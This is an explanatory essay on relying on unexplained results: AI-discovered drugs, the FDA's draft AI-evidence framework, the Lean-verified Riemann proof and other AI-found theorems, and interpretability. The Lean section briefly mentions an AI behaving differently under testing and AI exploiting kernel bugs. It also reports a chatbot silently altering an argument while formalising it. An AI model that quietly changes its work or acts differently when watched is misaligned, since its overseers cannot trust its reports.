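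The results of the first trial in people with the disease came out in 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 71 patients at 22 sites in China to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common in every group, though a few patients had liver problems. The researchers also measured how much air patients could blow out after a deep breath. According to Insilico Medicine (2026), this rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest single dose and fell by 20.3 in those on the placebo.

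That is a difference of 118.7 millilitres, but the drug group had only 18 patients and the placebo group 17. The published confidence intervals were 10.9 to 185.9 for the drug and −116.1 to 75.6 for the placebo. Combining them gives a range of roughly −11 to 249 for the difference, which just includes no effect. The result is promising but does not yet justify prescribing the drug.

Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reported that Insilico planned to skip the usual medium-sized trial in China. In July 2026 Insilico announced a phase 3 trial, the last stage before approval, in which 320 patients will take either rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. If half get each, and results vary between patients as much as before, the margin of error on the difference between the groups should shrink from about 130 millilitres to about 40. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico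 Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, quotes the chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, as saying that rentosertib would be "the first and only of its kind" if it beats standard care and changes the course of the disease. The full results can't arrive before the second half of 2027.

Even a clear gain in lung capacity wouldn't prove that patients live longer. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which often come before sudden death. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but in a randomised trial of two of these drugs, 63 patients died on the drugs and 26 on the placebo, in groups of nearly equal size.

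AI's involvement makes little difference to whether a treatment may be used before anyone knows how it works. The phase 3 trial would look the same if a chemist had proposed TNIK as the target.

### How sure is sure enough

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid making value judgments. No evidence makes a hypothesis completely certain, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand much better evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake *inductive risk*.

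A simple calculation makes the idea precise. Let p be the probability that a treatment works, B the benefit if it does, and H the harm if it doesn't, both compared with not using it. Using it is worthwhile on average if

p × B > (1 − p) × H

which is the same as

p > H / (B + H)

If B is 10 and H is 90, doctors should be more than 90 percent sure that the treatment works before they use it. If monitoring lets them stop early enough to reduce H to 10, they need only be more than 50 percent sure. If the drawbacks of monitoring amount to 1 whether or not the treatment works, B falls to 9, H rises to 11, and the threshold becomes 55 percent.

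This explains much of what doctors did before they knew how their treatments worked. In 1847, the B of an anaesthetic was enormous for an amputation but small for a toenail operation, while the risk of death from the anaesthetic was about the same. Blood tests make H much smaller for lithium. Monitoring pregnant women would not have reduced H for thalidomide, because the harm was to the child and nobody could see it in time. Yet in 1998 American regulators were able to approve thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, because strict rules to prevent its use in pregnancy had reduced H. Researchers found the protein through which it causes birth defects 12 years later.

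The formula also shows why one successful trial may not be enough. Trials, like laboratory tests, pass some drugs that don't work. If one in ten drugs entering large trials works, and a trial passes 80 percent of the drugs that work and 5 percent of those that don't, a drug that passes has a 64 percent chance of working. That is above a threshold of 50 percent but well below a threshold of 90 percent. If the drug passes a second, independent trial, the chance rises to about 97 percent. For decades American regulators normally asked for two successful trials.

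An explanation can affect both sides of the inequality. If biochemists have shown what K does, p rises, and if they can say which patients it will harm, doctors can avoid treating those patients and H falls. So understanding is valuable evidence on this account, but doctors can make up for its absence with trials and monitoring.

Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists should only report the value of p and let doctors and regulators supply B and H. This division of labour is sensible where it is possible, but Rudner had already pointed out that a scientist who reports a probability has to accept that the probability is right. The philosopher Heather Douglas later added that scientists also make such decisions long before they report anything. Her best example comes from research on dioxin, a toxic chemical, in which pathologists had to decide whether each slide of rat liver showed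 a tumour. Different experts counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides. A pathologist who counts the doubtful cases will make dioxin look more dangerous than one who doesn't, and someone reading only the final probability can't see which choice she made.

Douglas thinks values may help scientists decide how much evidence is enough, but they are never evidence themselves. For example, a company's hopes for K are no reason to think that it works.

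The formula assumes that someone can measure benefits and harms on one scale. It compares using a treatment only with not using it, although the best choice may be to wait for another trial. It also allows a benefit to one person to offset harm to another.

### The FDA's framework for AI evidence

Companies also use AI to produce evidence about drugs, for example to predict which patients will suffer a side effect. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a way to judge such evidence in its draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). The draft does not cover AI that only helps to discover drugs, so it would not apply to how Insilico found rentosertib. In effect, the FDA treats an AI-designed molecule as a lead and relies on later tests.

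For everything else, the company first states the question that the model will help to answer and exactly how it will use the model. It then assesses the "model risk", which combines the model's influence (how much the decision depends on it compared with other evidence) and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. The remaining steps are to plan how to show that the model is good enough, carry out the plan, report the results and decide whether the model is adequate. The higher the risk, the stricter the tests should be. The FDA gives two invented examples.

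| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| What the model decides | Which trial participants can go home after a dose that may cause a life-threatening reaction | Whether each vial contains the right amount |
| Other checks | None | Staff measure a sample from every batch |
| Model's influence | High | Low |
| Consequences of a mistake | High | High |
| Model risk | High | Medium |

The draft contains no formula, but calculating the threshold for sending a participant home shows why Drug A needs such strict tests. Suppose a reaction at home does 500 times as much harm as avoiding a night in hospital does good. The model should then send a participant home only if the chance that she is safe exceeds 500/501, or about 99.8 percent. Showing that the model reaches this level would take about 1,500 test cases without a mistake. If hourly calls from a nurse reduced the harm to 50 times the benefit,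 the threshold would drop to 98 percent and about 150 cases without a mistake would be enough.

If a model isn't good enough, the FDA suggests several remedies, most of which correspond to a term in the inequality. The company can make p easier to establish by adding other kinds of evidence, testing the model more rigorously or giving it more data. It can also add controls that reduce the harm. Otherwise it has to change the model or stop using it for that purpose.

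The FDA's definition of model risk leaves out the benefit, B, although the agency weighs it when it decides on the drug as a whole. This seems to be a weakness, because a model that lets dying patients into a trial could have the same influence, and the same consequences if it goes wrong, as one that saves a company some paperwork, but the first justifies accepting more risk.

The draft is mostly reliabilist. It acknowledges that people may have trouble understanding how a model reaches its conclusions, and asks developers how they built it, what data they used and how well it performs on independent data. It doesn't ask them to explain individual predictions. If a person will be involved, it recommends testing the person and the model together. It also recommends continued monitoring where a model stays in use, because its inputs may change. Both recommendations would have suited the sepsis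 model that hospitals adopted before anyone outside had checked it.

In mid-2026, 18 months after the FDA drafted the framework, Drug Discovery News still listed it as "pending finalization". Even a final version would be a recommendation that companies could depart from. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* reports that the agency and its European counterpart have since agreed on ten general principles. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the departures of the FDA's commissioner and chief AI officer had made its AI plans uncertain. In November, FDA (2026) still described a regulatory framework as a key priority.

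### Who answers for the decision

The FDA's draft leaves responsibility with people. A company must meet its legal duties to watch for side effects after a drug goes on sale "regardless of the technology utilized", and a factory's quality control unit is responsible for the final product even if an AI inspects every vial. A company therefore can't excuse a bad batch by saying nobody could have known what the network would do.

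There is also a good reason not to let the company set the threshold. Suppose it would gain 10 from selling a drug that works and lose 10 from selling one that doesn't, while patients would gain 10 or lose 90. The company would want to sell the drug once it had a 50 percent chance of working, but patients should want it to wait for 90 percent. Regulators exist partly to close this gap, and courts help by making companies pay for harm. A regulator can also be too cautious, because people blame it for deaths from a drug it approved but rarely for deaths caused by delaying one.

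The urgent-need track that Heidari and Mohseni propose would raise the same problem. It matters that the people affected would decide whether to use the track, because a company that stands to profit from a faster search is a poor judge of whether the need is exceptional.

Patients can also reasonably disagree, because B and H differ from one patient to another. Someone with advanced lung fibrosis and perhaps a year to live might accept a drug with a 30 percent chance of working, while someone with mild disease would be wise to refuse it. A doctor can tell each patient how strong the evidence is, which patients the trial left out, and that nobody knows how the drug works, but can't work out the threshold without asking what the patient most wants and fears. Morton's patient in 1846 had an easier choice because he knew what the operation would be like without ether.

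## Whether a machine-checked proof needs someone who understands it

A theorem with a correct proof holds in every case it covers, whereas a drug that worked in every trial may still fail in the next patient. Mathematics is therefore the best place to ask what is missing when people know that a result is right but not why. The largest example so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that programs have checked in full but nobody has read from beginning to end.

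### The hypothesis and its proof

Prime numbers (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on) become rarer as numbers get larger. A standard formula, li(x), estimates how many there are up to x. Up to a million there are 78,498 primes, and the estimate is too high by 130. Bernhard Riemann found that the size of such errors depends on the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

The sum works only when the real part of s is greater than 1, but mathematicians can extend the function to every other complex number except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. In 1859 Riemann proposed that all those other zeros have real part ½. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that this would give the best possible control over how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld worked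 out that if Riemann was right, then for every x above 2,657 the error is less than

√x × ln x / 8π

For a million, Schoenfeld's bound on the error is about 550. Nobody could ever count the primes up to 10^100, but the bound means that roughly the first 46 digits of the estimate are correct.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It also covers the Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19. He published it only as about 17 million lines of code in the language Lean, with no readable paper. Torres reports that the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading the code at ten seconds a line would take about 24 years of full-time work.

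### How Lean checks a proof

Suppose a Lean library contains the theorem that every number divisible by 4 is even. To conclude that 12 is even, a proof has to cite that theorem, apply it to 12, and include a proof that 12 is divisible by 4. A program called the kernel checks that these pieces fit together exactly and rejects the proof if one is missing. Every proof in Lean is built from steps of this kind.

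The steps trace back to axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. The Riemann proof uses only the three standard ones. Roughly, they state that logically equivalent statements count as equal, that one can pick an element from any nonempty collection, and that one can treat equivalent objects as a single object. Few people build proofs directly from the axioms, because volunteers have built Mathlib, a large library of checked definitions and theorems. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) gives Mathlib as his main reason for using Lean.

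*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the kernel as a small trusted component that has to check every proof. As long as the kernel works, a careless or dishonest author can't get a false theorem accepted. It therefore matters little here whether Claude behaves differently when someone is testing it.

### Four questions about the code

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London listed four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered yes to all four and expressed "full confidence" in the proof.

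Buzzard's first question is whether the formal statement matches the one mathematicians have in mind. He gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. This version is false in Lean, although it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Some statements are also very long. One formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not in Mathlib. Of about 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code in October 2026, around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI had never said it did. The Riemann hypothesis was an easier case, because Mathlib already contained a short statement of it that experts had examined.

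The code must also compile, which means Lean can process every file without an error. This can be hard to check. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and the company had to lend him a machine with 500 gigabytes. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled with no errors.

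The next question is whether the code proves that statement or only one that resembles it. A file somewhere in the 17 million lines could have given "zeta" a different meaning, so volunteers wrote the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib. Two independent programs confirmed that this statement matched the theorem Alpöge's code proves.

The last question is whether the proof is valid or exploits a bug in the kernel. Such bugs exist, and AI has become very good at finding them, as Lean's creator acknowledges in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). The best precaution is to check the proof with several kernels written by different people in different programming languages. One, nanoda, accepted the Riemann proof after 28 minutes. Another, con-leche, took about three minutes and comes with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem if ordinary set theory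 is consistent. The kernels checked an exported copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not affect them.

The case for trusting con-leche is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound. Claude wrote both the program and that proof, under Joachim Breitner's supervision. If a bug in the kernel affects the soundness proof, that proof guarantees nothing. But con-leche would still be a separate program that had accepted the Riemann proof, as nanoda and others did. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, points out that the Riemann proof could be wrong only if all of these programs had failed.

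### The lines that people still have to read

No program can confirm that a formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the 20 or so lines that someone has to read to know what Alpöge's code proves. In words, Mathlib's version of the hypothesis is that every complex number at which the zeta function equals zero has real part ½, except the negative even numbers and the number 1.

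Without the clause about negative even numbers, the statement would be false, because ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 is not ½. The zeta function has no value at 1, but in Lean every function must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives it an arbitrary one there, about −0.977. If that value had happened to be 0, a statement without the clause about 1 would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. David Loeffler's first formal version of the hypothesis lacked this clause, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem.

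Formalizing a theorem as a false statement is a fairly safe mistake, since nobody can prove the statement and the error will probably come to light. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. For example, a version of the Riemann hypothesis that covered only numbers with real part greater than 1 would be trivially true, because the zeta function has no zeros there, and every kernel would accept a one-page proof of it. So even people who care only about correctness need someone who understands the statement and the definitions it uses.

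### When the written proof is a different proof

Many AI-generated proofs come in two versions, one in English and one in Lean, and it is tempting to take the Lean version as a check on the English one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show why this can go wrong. They gave a chatbot a faulty argument that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

The argument factored the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it equals −1 at x = 0, where the left side equals 1. When asked to turn this argument into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the written proof is still wrong.

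Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the written proof and the Lean code in OpenAI's work showing that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time. At one point the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean theorem needs five, so it proves less. Elsewhere the Lean code reaches a different bound by a different argument. They conclude that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and that referees should examine the paper as carefully as any other. They don't claim that the written proof contains a mistake.

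A written explanation of a machine-checked proof can be wrong, or describe a different argument, even when the theorem is secure. Alpöge's release avoided this problem by having no written version, but the problem will return as people write explanations of his proof, particularly if they use AI.

### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians had a smaller version of this debate after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Appel and Haken reduced all possible maps to fewer than 2,000 arrangements and used a computer to check them, which took more than 1,000 hours.

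In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that nobody could survey the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, meaning read it through and see that it works. He imagined Martian mathematicians who so admire a genius called Simon that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought mathematicians who accepted the four-colour theorem were treating a computer in much the same way. They could still know the theorem, in his view, but their knowledge would rest partly on a kind of experiment, as knowledge in physics does.

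Some parts of Tymoczko's argument have held up better than others. Wang (2026) writes in *Programs and Proofs* that the proof assistant Rocq verified the four-colour theorem in 2005. People no longer had to trust a program written for that one problem, only a general checker they had tested on many others. Nobody accepts "Claude says" as a step in the Riemann proof. But he was right that belief in such a theorem depends on computers having worked properly, which is a fact about the world. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) similarly holds that earlier technology moved the standard of proof towards that of the natural sciences.

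This is a weak reason to prefer proofs that people can read, because readers are less dependable than kernels. If a 940-page proof has ten steps per page, and each step independently has a 99.99 percent chance of being right, the chance that all 9,400 are right is about 39 percent. Torres recounts that on the day Alpöge's code appeared, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. An expert had been reading the draft for months, but about eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people using AI models had reported problems.

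Even without AI, people can verify a proof they don't fully understand. The mathematician Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his own proofs, and Johan Commelin led a team that checked it in Lean. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), the project behind the software, the team also simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

### What a proof is for

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that mathematicians want more from a proof than certainty. Until recently, anyone who proved a new theorem had to grasp the ideas that make it true, and could pass them on. Proofs also provide what De Toffoli and Duede call non-testimonial reasons, meaning that a reader can, in principle, go through the argument herself instead of taking someone's word for it. They admit that ordinary proofs are full of gaps, unstated assumptions and small mistakes,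 but other mathematicians can find and repair these because they understand the argument.

The point about testimony is less convincing than the point about ideas. A sceptic with a large enough computer can run con-leche on the Riemann proof in under four minutes, without trusting Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude. She has to trust the checker, but with most long human proofs she would have to trust the referees. *全球数学界继续用AI攻克黎曼猜想* (王, 2026), an account of the volunteers' work on the proof, reports that Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins University found the lack of transparency about the discovery unsettling, but stressed that anyone can check and simplify a proof in Lean.

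De Toffoli and Duede are right that 17 million lines of code give mathematicians almost nothing to discuss at a blackboard. Whether this matters depends on what people want the theorem for. Langley (2026) observes in *We have proof automation now* that, at least in theory, a proof's contents are irrelevant once its statement is correct. This makes good sense for software, which is his subject, because a programmer who proves that a program never loses data wants to use the program and will probably never look at the proof again. Mathematicians often care more about the proof than the theorem, because the methods in the proof may solve other problems.

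Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, builds a practical argument on this difference in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026). Solving open problems used to be a good measure of progress, because people who solved a hard problem usually developed new techniques, trained students and improved the theory on the way. AI can now deliver the solution without the rest. Tao divides the work into five stages:

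1. generating a proof;
2. verifying it;
3. explaining it clearly;
4. getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it;
5. working it into the standard theory of the field, with the right proof in place of the first one.

AI has sped up the first two stages far more than the others, so he expects proofs to pile up before the later ones. OpenAI's October release alone contained 722 papers. If an expert needs two weeks to digest each paper, one expert would need about 28 years to digest them all.

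Tao also warns that AI can make a proof too smooth. Human authors tend to slow down, apologise or add an extra lemma where they had trouble, so readers can see where the hard part is. A polished text that presents every step as equally easy is pleasant to read but hard to learn from. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Tao recommending less credit for being first to solve a problem and more for exposition, refereeing and other work that helps people digest results.

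This seems right even for people who care only about new results. Today's AI models learned mathematics from textbooks and papers that people spent generations improving, so later discoveries may depend on somebody continuing that work. It is less clear that people will always have to do it. Tao thinks AI is least able to speed up the last stage, but nobody has had much chance to test this.

### Using the theorem now

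Now that the Riemann hypothesis has been proved, mathematicians can use it without waiting for an explanation. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that they have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". Schoenfeld's bound was one of these for 50 years and now holds unconditionally. Each of these arguments requires only that the hypothesis is true, so the argument holds even if nobody knows why.

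People who use a machine-checked proof do need to check which hypothesis their own argument assumes. The fraction 1/7 is 0.142857142857…, which repeats every six digits, the longest possible cycle for 7. In 1967 Christopher Hooley showed that infinitely many primes have this property if the Riemann hypothesis also holds for Dedekind zeta functions. People often call that assumption the "generalised Riemann hypothesis", but they use the same name for the version about Dirichlet L-functions. Sutherland specifies that Alpöge's proof covers only Dirichlet L-functions, which are not all the functions Hooley's argument needs. Someone who relied on the name alone could easily apply the proof to Hooley's result by mistake.

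This danger is much smaller than in medicine or engineering, where a false assumption may stay hidden until something goes wrong. A careful reader can find the gap by comparing two short statements, or by writing the whole argument in Lean, which would reject it.

### How far people understand the argument

On the day of the release, Tao ranked this result last of three new ones by how well people had digested them, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Even Alpöge had not yet mastered some of the mathematics it uses. A few days later Buzzard said, as McBurnett quotes him, that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

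But people soon worked out its outline. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three parts. The first shows that certain weighted sums over the primes stay below a limit throughout arbitrarily late stretches of the number line. The second shows that a zero of the zeta function with real part greater than ½ would push those sums past the limit, so no such zero exists. The third uses a symmetry of the function. Any nontrivial zero with real part less than ½ would have a mirror image with real part greater than ½, so every nontrivial zero must have real part ½. Mathematicians understand the last two parts well but have difficulty with the first, which draws on several advanced areas of number theory.

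The code has also become much shorter. Volunteers began trimming it within days, mostly with AI, and one group of more than 100 people removed about half a million lines. On 25 November a team at Anthropic cut it further than any of the volunteers had, to about 300,000 lines in one version, less than 2 percent of the original, and 76,000 in a more compact one. At ten seconds a line, someone could read the compact version in about five working weeks. But its lines are denser, and a reader could follow every step without seeing why the argument works.

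The most detailed written account so far is a 265-page draft by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, written with the help of three AI systems. Rubinstein (2026) states in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the draft reduces the hard part to 13 assumptions and doesn't prove any of them outright. Readers who want to know why those assumptions hold still have to read the Lean code.

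The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, has not yet awarded the prize. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, the institute accepts that a proof has been "found and formally verified" but expects the path to "rigorous human understanding" to be difficult. Its rules concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". This is sensible because the programs have already established that the theorem is true, so the money can do more good as a reward for explaining it.

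### Why the case does not carry over to empirical science

Unexplained results about drugs or the weather are less safe to rely on than the Riemann proof, because they may fail outside the range in which they were tested, and a proof has no such range. The estimate li(x) shows how a pattern can fail this way. According to plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, it has never been below the true number of primes for any x up to 10^19, yet mathematicians have proved that it falls below near 1.4 × 10^316. A model that had learned from the known cases that the estimate is always too high would have a perfect record and still be wrong. Computers had likewise found trillions of zeros of the zeta function on Riemann's line, which was good evidence but left the rest uncertain, whereas the proof covers all of them.

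It can do so because the zeta function, unlike a kidney, is exactly what its definition makes it. The program described earlier checked 16.8 million combinations of medicines to see whether any could push K, the invented kidney drug, above a safe level in the blood. If an AI system turned that calculation into a Lean proof and every kernel accepted it, doctors would know that the equations imply K is safe in every combination. But if the equations left out an enzyme that some patients lack, K could still poison those patients, and no kernel would detect the omission.

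The Navier–Stokes proof has the same limit. The equations treat a fluid as continuous, but water consists of molecules, so a proof that a solution can break down doesn't mean that water in a real pipe will. Engineers would have to find out by experiment how closely water follows the equations in the extreme conditions near a breakdown, and those experiments, like any others, would cover only a limited range of conditions.

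## Whether an explanation can be recovered afterwards

Aspirin went unexplained for 74 years after chemists first made a pure form of it, and Balmer's formula went unexplained for 28. People used both before they understood them. If explanations usually follow, people who rely on an unexplained AI result will only lack an explanation for a time. Otherwise, AI will leave people with a growing stock of results that they can use but never understand. People have already explained some AI-derived results, a few of them within days.

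### Two explanations that came quickly

In July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. The problem is about maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The conjecture is that any such map that can be reversed near every point can be reversed overall, so no two starting points lead to the same result. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that the announcement credited the AI system Claude Fable with work leading to the counterexample.

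Anyone can check the counterexample in a few minutes. A standard calculation shows that the map is reversible near every point, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). But the check makes the example look like an improbable coincidence. Tao's blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) points out that roughly 1,300 equations have to hold at once, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

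Tao's post appeared the day after the announcement, and by then mathematicians had already found a geometric explanation, which he reworked in simpler terms. It starts from ordinary multiplication. For example, x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 equals (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), so there are three ways to write it as a linear factor times a quadratic one:

- (x − 1)(x² − 5x + 6)
- (x − 2)(x² − 4x + 3)
- (x − 3)(x² − 3x + 2)

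The product alone doesn't show which pair of factors it came from, but someone who also knows roughly what the pair was can work it out, as long as the two factors have no root in common. Multiplication is therefore reversible locally but not overall, which is what a counterexample needs. The rest of the argument restricts the set of pairs to one that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao proves that one particular restriction works, but writes that he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" of why. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, takes a different approach and explains which terms appear in the map but not their coefficients.

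The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n switches on or off to meet a list of conditions that each involve three switches. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it with algorithms that their AI models had found. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted proofs designed to be simple. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes an 18-page elementary proof that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted a month later. They used ChatGPT extensively but attribute the main ideas to themselves.

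People soon understood this result fully, because they could also say where it stops being useful and apply it to new cases. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider) calculated that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) extended the result to a much more general model of computation. Hundreds of published results had relied on the hypothesis, and *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) showed how a weaker assumption from 1990 could replace it.

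Understanding a proof can take much longer than checking it, even when people wrote it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls checking every step of a difficult proof as a new graduate student in 1985. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he had none. He only really understood the theorem years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof.

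### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Nobody had to look inside an AI system to explain these theorems, but Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked inside AlphaZero in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They wanted to know whether this Google DeepMind program, which became far stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself, had ideas that people could learn.

The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, and searched for directions associated with particular plans. They checked the method on known chess themes. Pushing the network's activity further in a theme's direction made it solve more puzzles on that theme, so the network was using the information. They then looked for new concepts, and kept only those that they could teach to another AI system and that contained something absent from human games.

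Four leading grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop forward to provoke an enemy pawn into advancing, then retreated the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it immediately. The advanced pawn later became a weakness.

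| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The grandmasters' combined score on the puzzles rose from 25 to 46 percent. This is encouraging, but with so few puzzles the margin of error on the improvement is about 18 percentage points. The new puzzles may also have been easier, and there was no comparison group that practised on unrelated puzzles. At least one grandmaster seems not to have learned one of the concepts. A solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the study measured how well the players could predict AlphaZero and didn't test whether they won more games.

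### A law from a network and a clue from another

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, recovered a complete formula. They trained a network on 30 years of positions for 31 bodies, comprising the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. One part of the network calculated an interaction between each pair of bodies, and each body had one adjustable number that served as its mass. The researchers then ran symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, on that part, and the best formula it found was Newton's law of gravitation.

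The formula predicted the orbits much more accurately than the network it came from. It should also work at distances outside the network's training data. But the researchers had built a lot of physics into the network. It had to obey Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) and his third (the forces between two bodies are equal and opposite). The transformer that predicted orbits without learning the law of gravity had no such constraints. Lemos and colleagues also knew which formula they were hoping to find. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) describes a case where nobody knew what formula to expect. An earlier version of the method found a new formula for the concentration of dark matter, although the data came from a simulation.

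In biology, an explanation taken from a model usually needs a laboratory test. In 2023 a team led by James Collins at MIT trained networks on about 39,000 compounds to predict which would stop the growth of a dangerous bacterium, *Staphylococcus aureus*. The team then used a search program to look for the part of each of the most promising molecules that was responsible for its high score. When the team tested 283 compounds, those containing the parts identified by the program were more likely to work. One group of these compounds reduced drug-resistant infections in mice. The explanation identified which part of the molecule mattered, but the team needed further experiments to find out what the compounds did to the bacteria.

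### Why a faithful explanation is not enough

Researchers often hope that if a model predicts well, an accurate account of how it works will also show how the world works. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that such an account can't show this by itself. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. To find out whether a model is reliable, researchers compare its predictions with what happens.
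2. To find out whether a post-hoc explanation is faithful, they compare it with the model.
3. Neither comparison involves the structure of the phenomenon, meaning the causes and mechanisms behind the outcomes.
4. Two models can make the same predictions in different ways, and each can have a faithful explanation.
5. At least one of those explanations is then wrong about the phenomenon, although both pass the two checks. Passing the checks is therefore not enough to justify believing either.

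Suppose a sealed machine adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n, one at a time. One model of the machine does the same, and another calculates n(n + 1)/2. Both models give the right answer for every n, such as 5,050 for n = 100. A faithful explanation of the second model, that it multiplies two numbers and halves the result, would be wrong as an explanation of the machine. Testing more values of n would not reveal the error, and neither would explaining the model in more detail. Someone could discover it by opening the machine, or by noticing that the machine takes ten times as long when n is ten times as large.

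Oh and Jin apply this to the networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on X-rays. Maps accurately showed what those networks relied on, but not whether the lungs or the letters marking left and right had anything to do with the disease. People knew that only the lungs did because they knew about X-rays. Testing at more hospitals also can't expose a shortcut that works in all of them, such as a difference in how sick and healthy patients are positioned. Someone would have to create a case in which the shortcut fails, for example by positioning a sick patient like a healthy one.

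Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation can suggest how a phenomenon might work, provided that it fits with other knowledge or that people can test it. People can test most such suggestions, so this condition is easy to meet.

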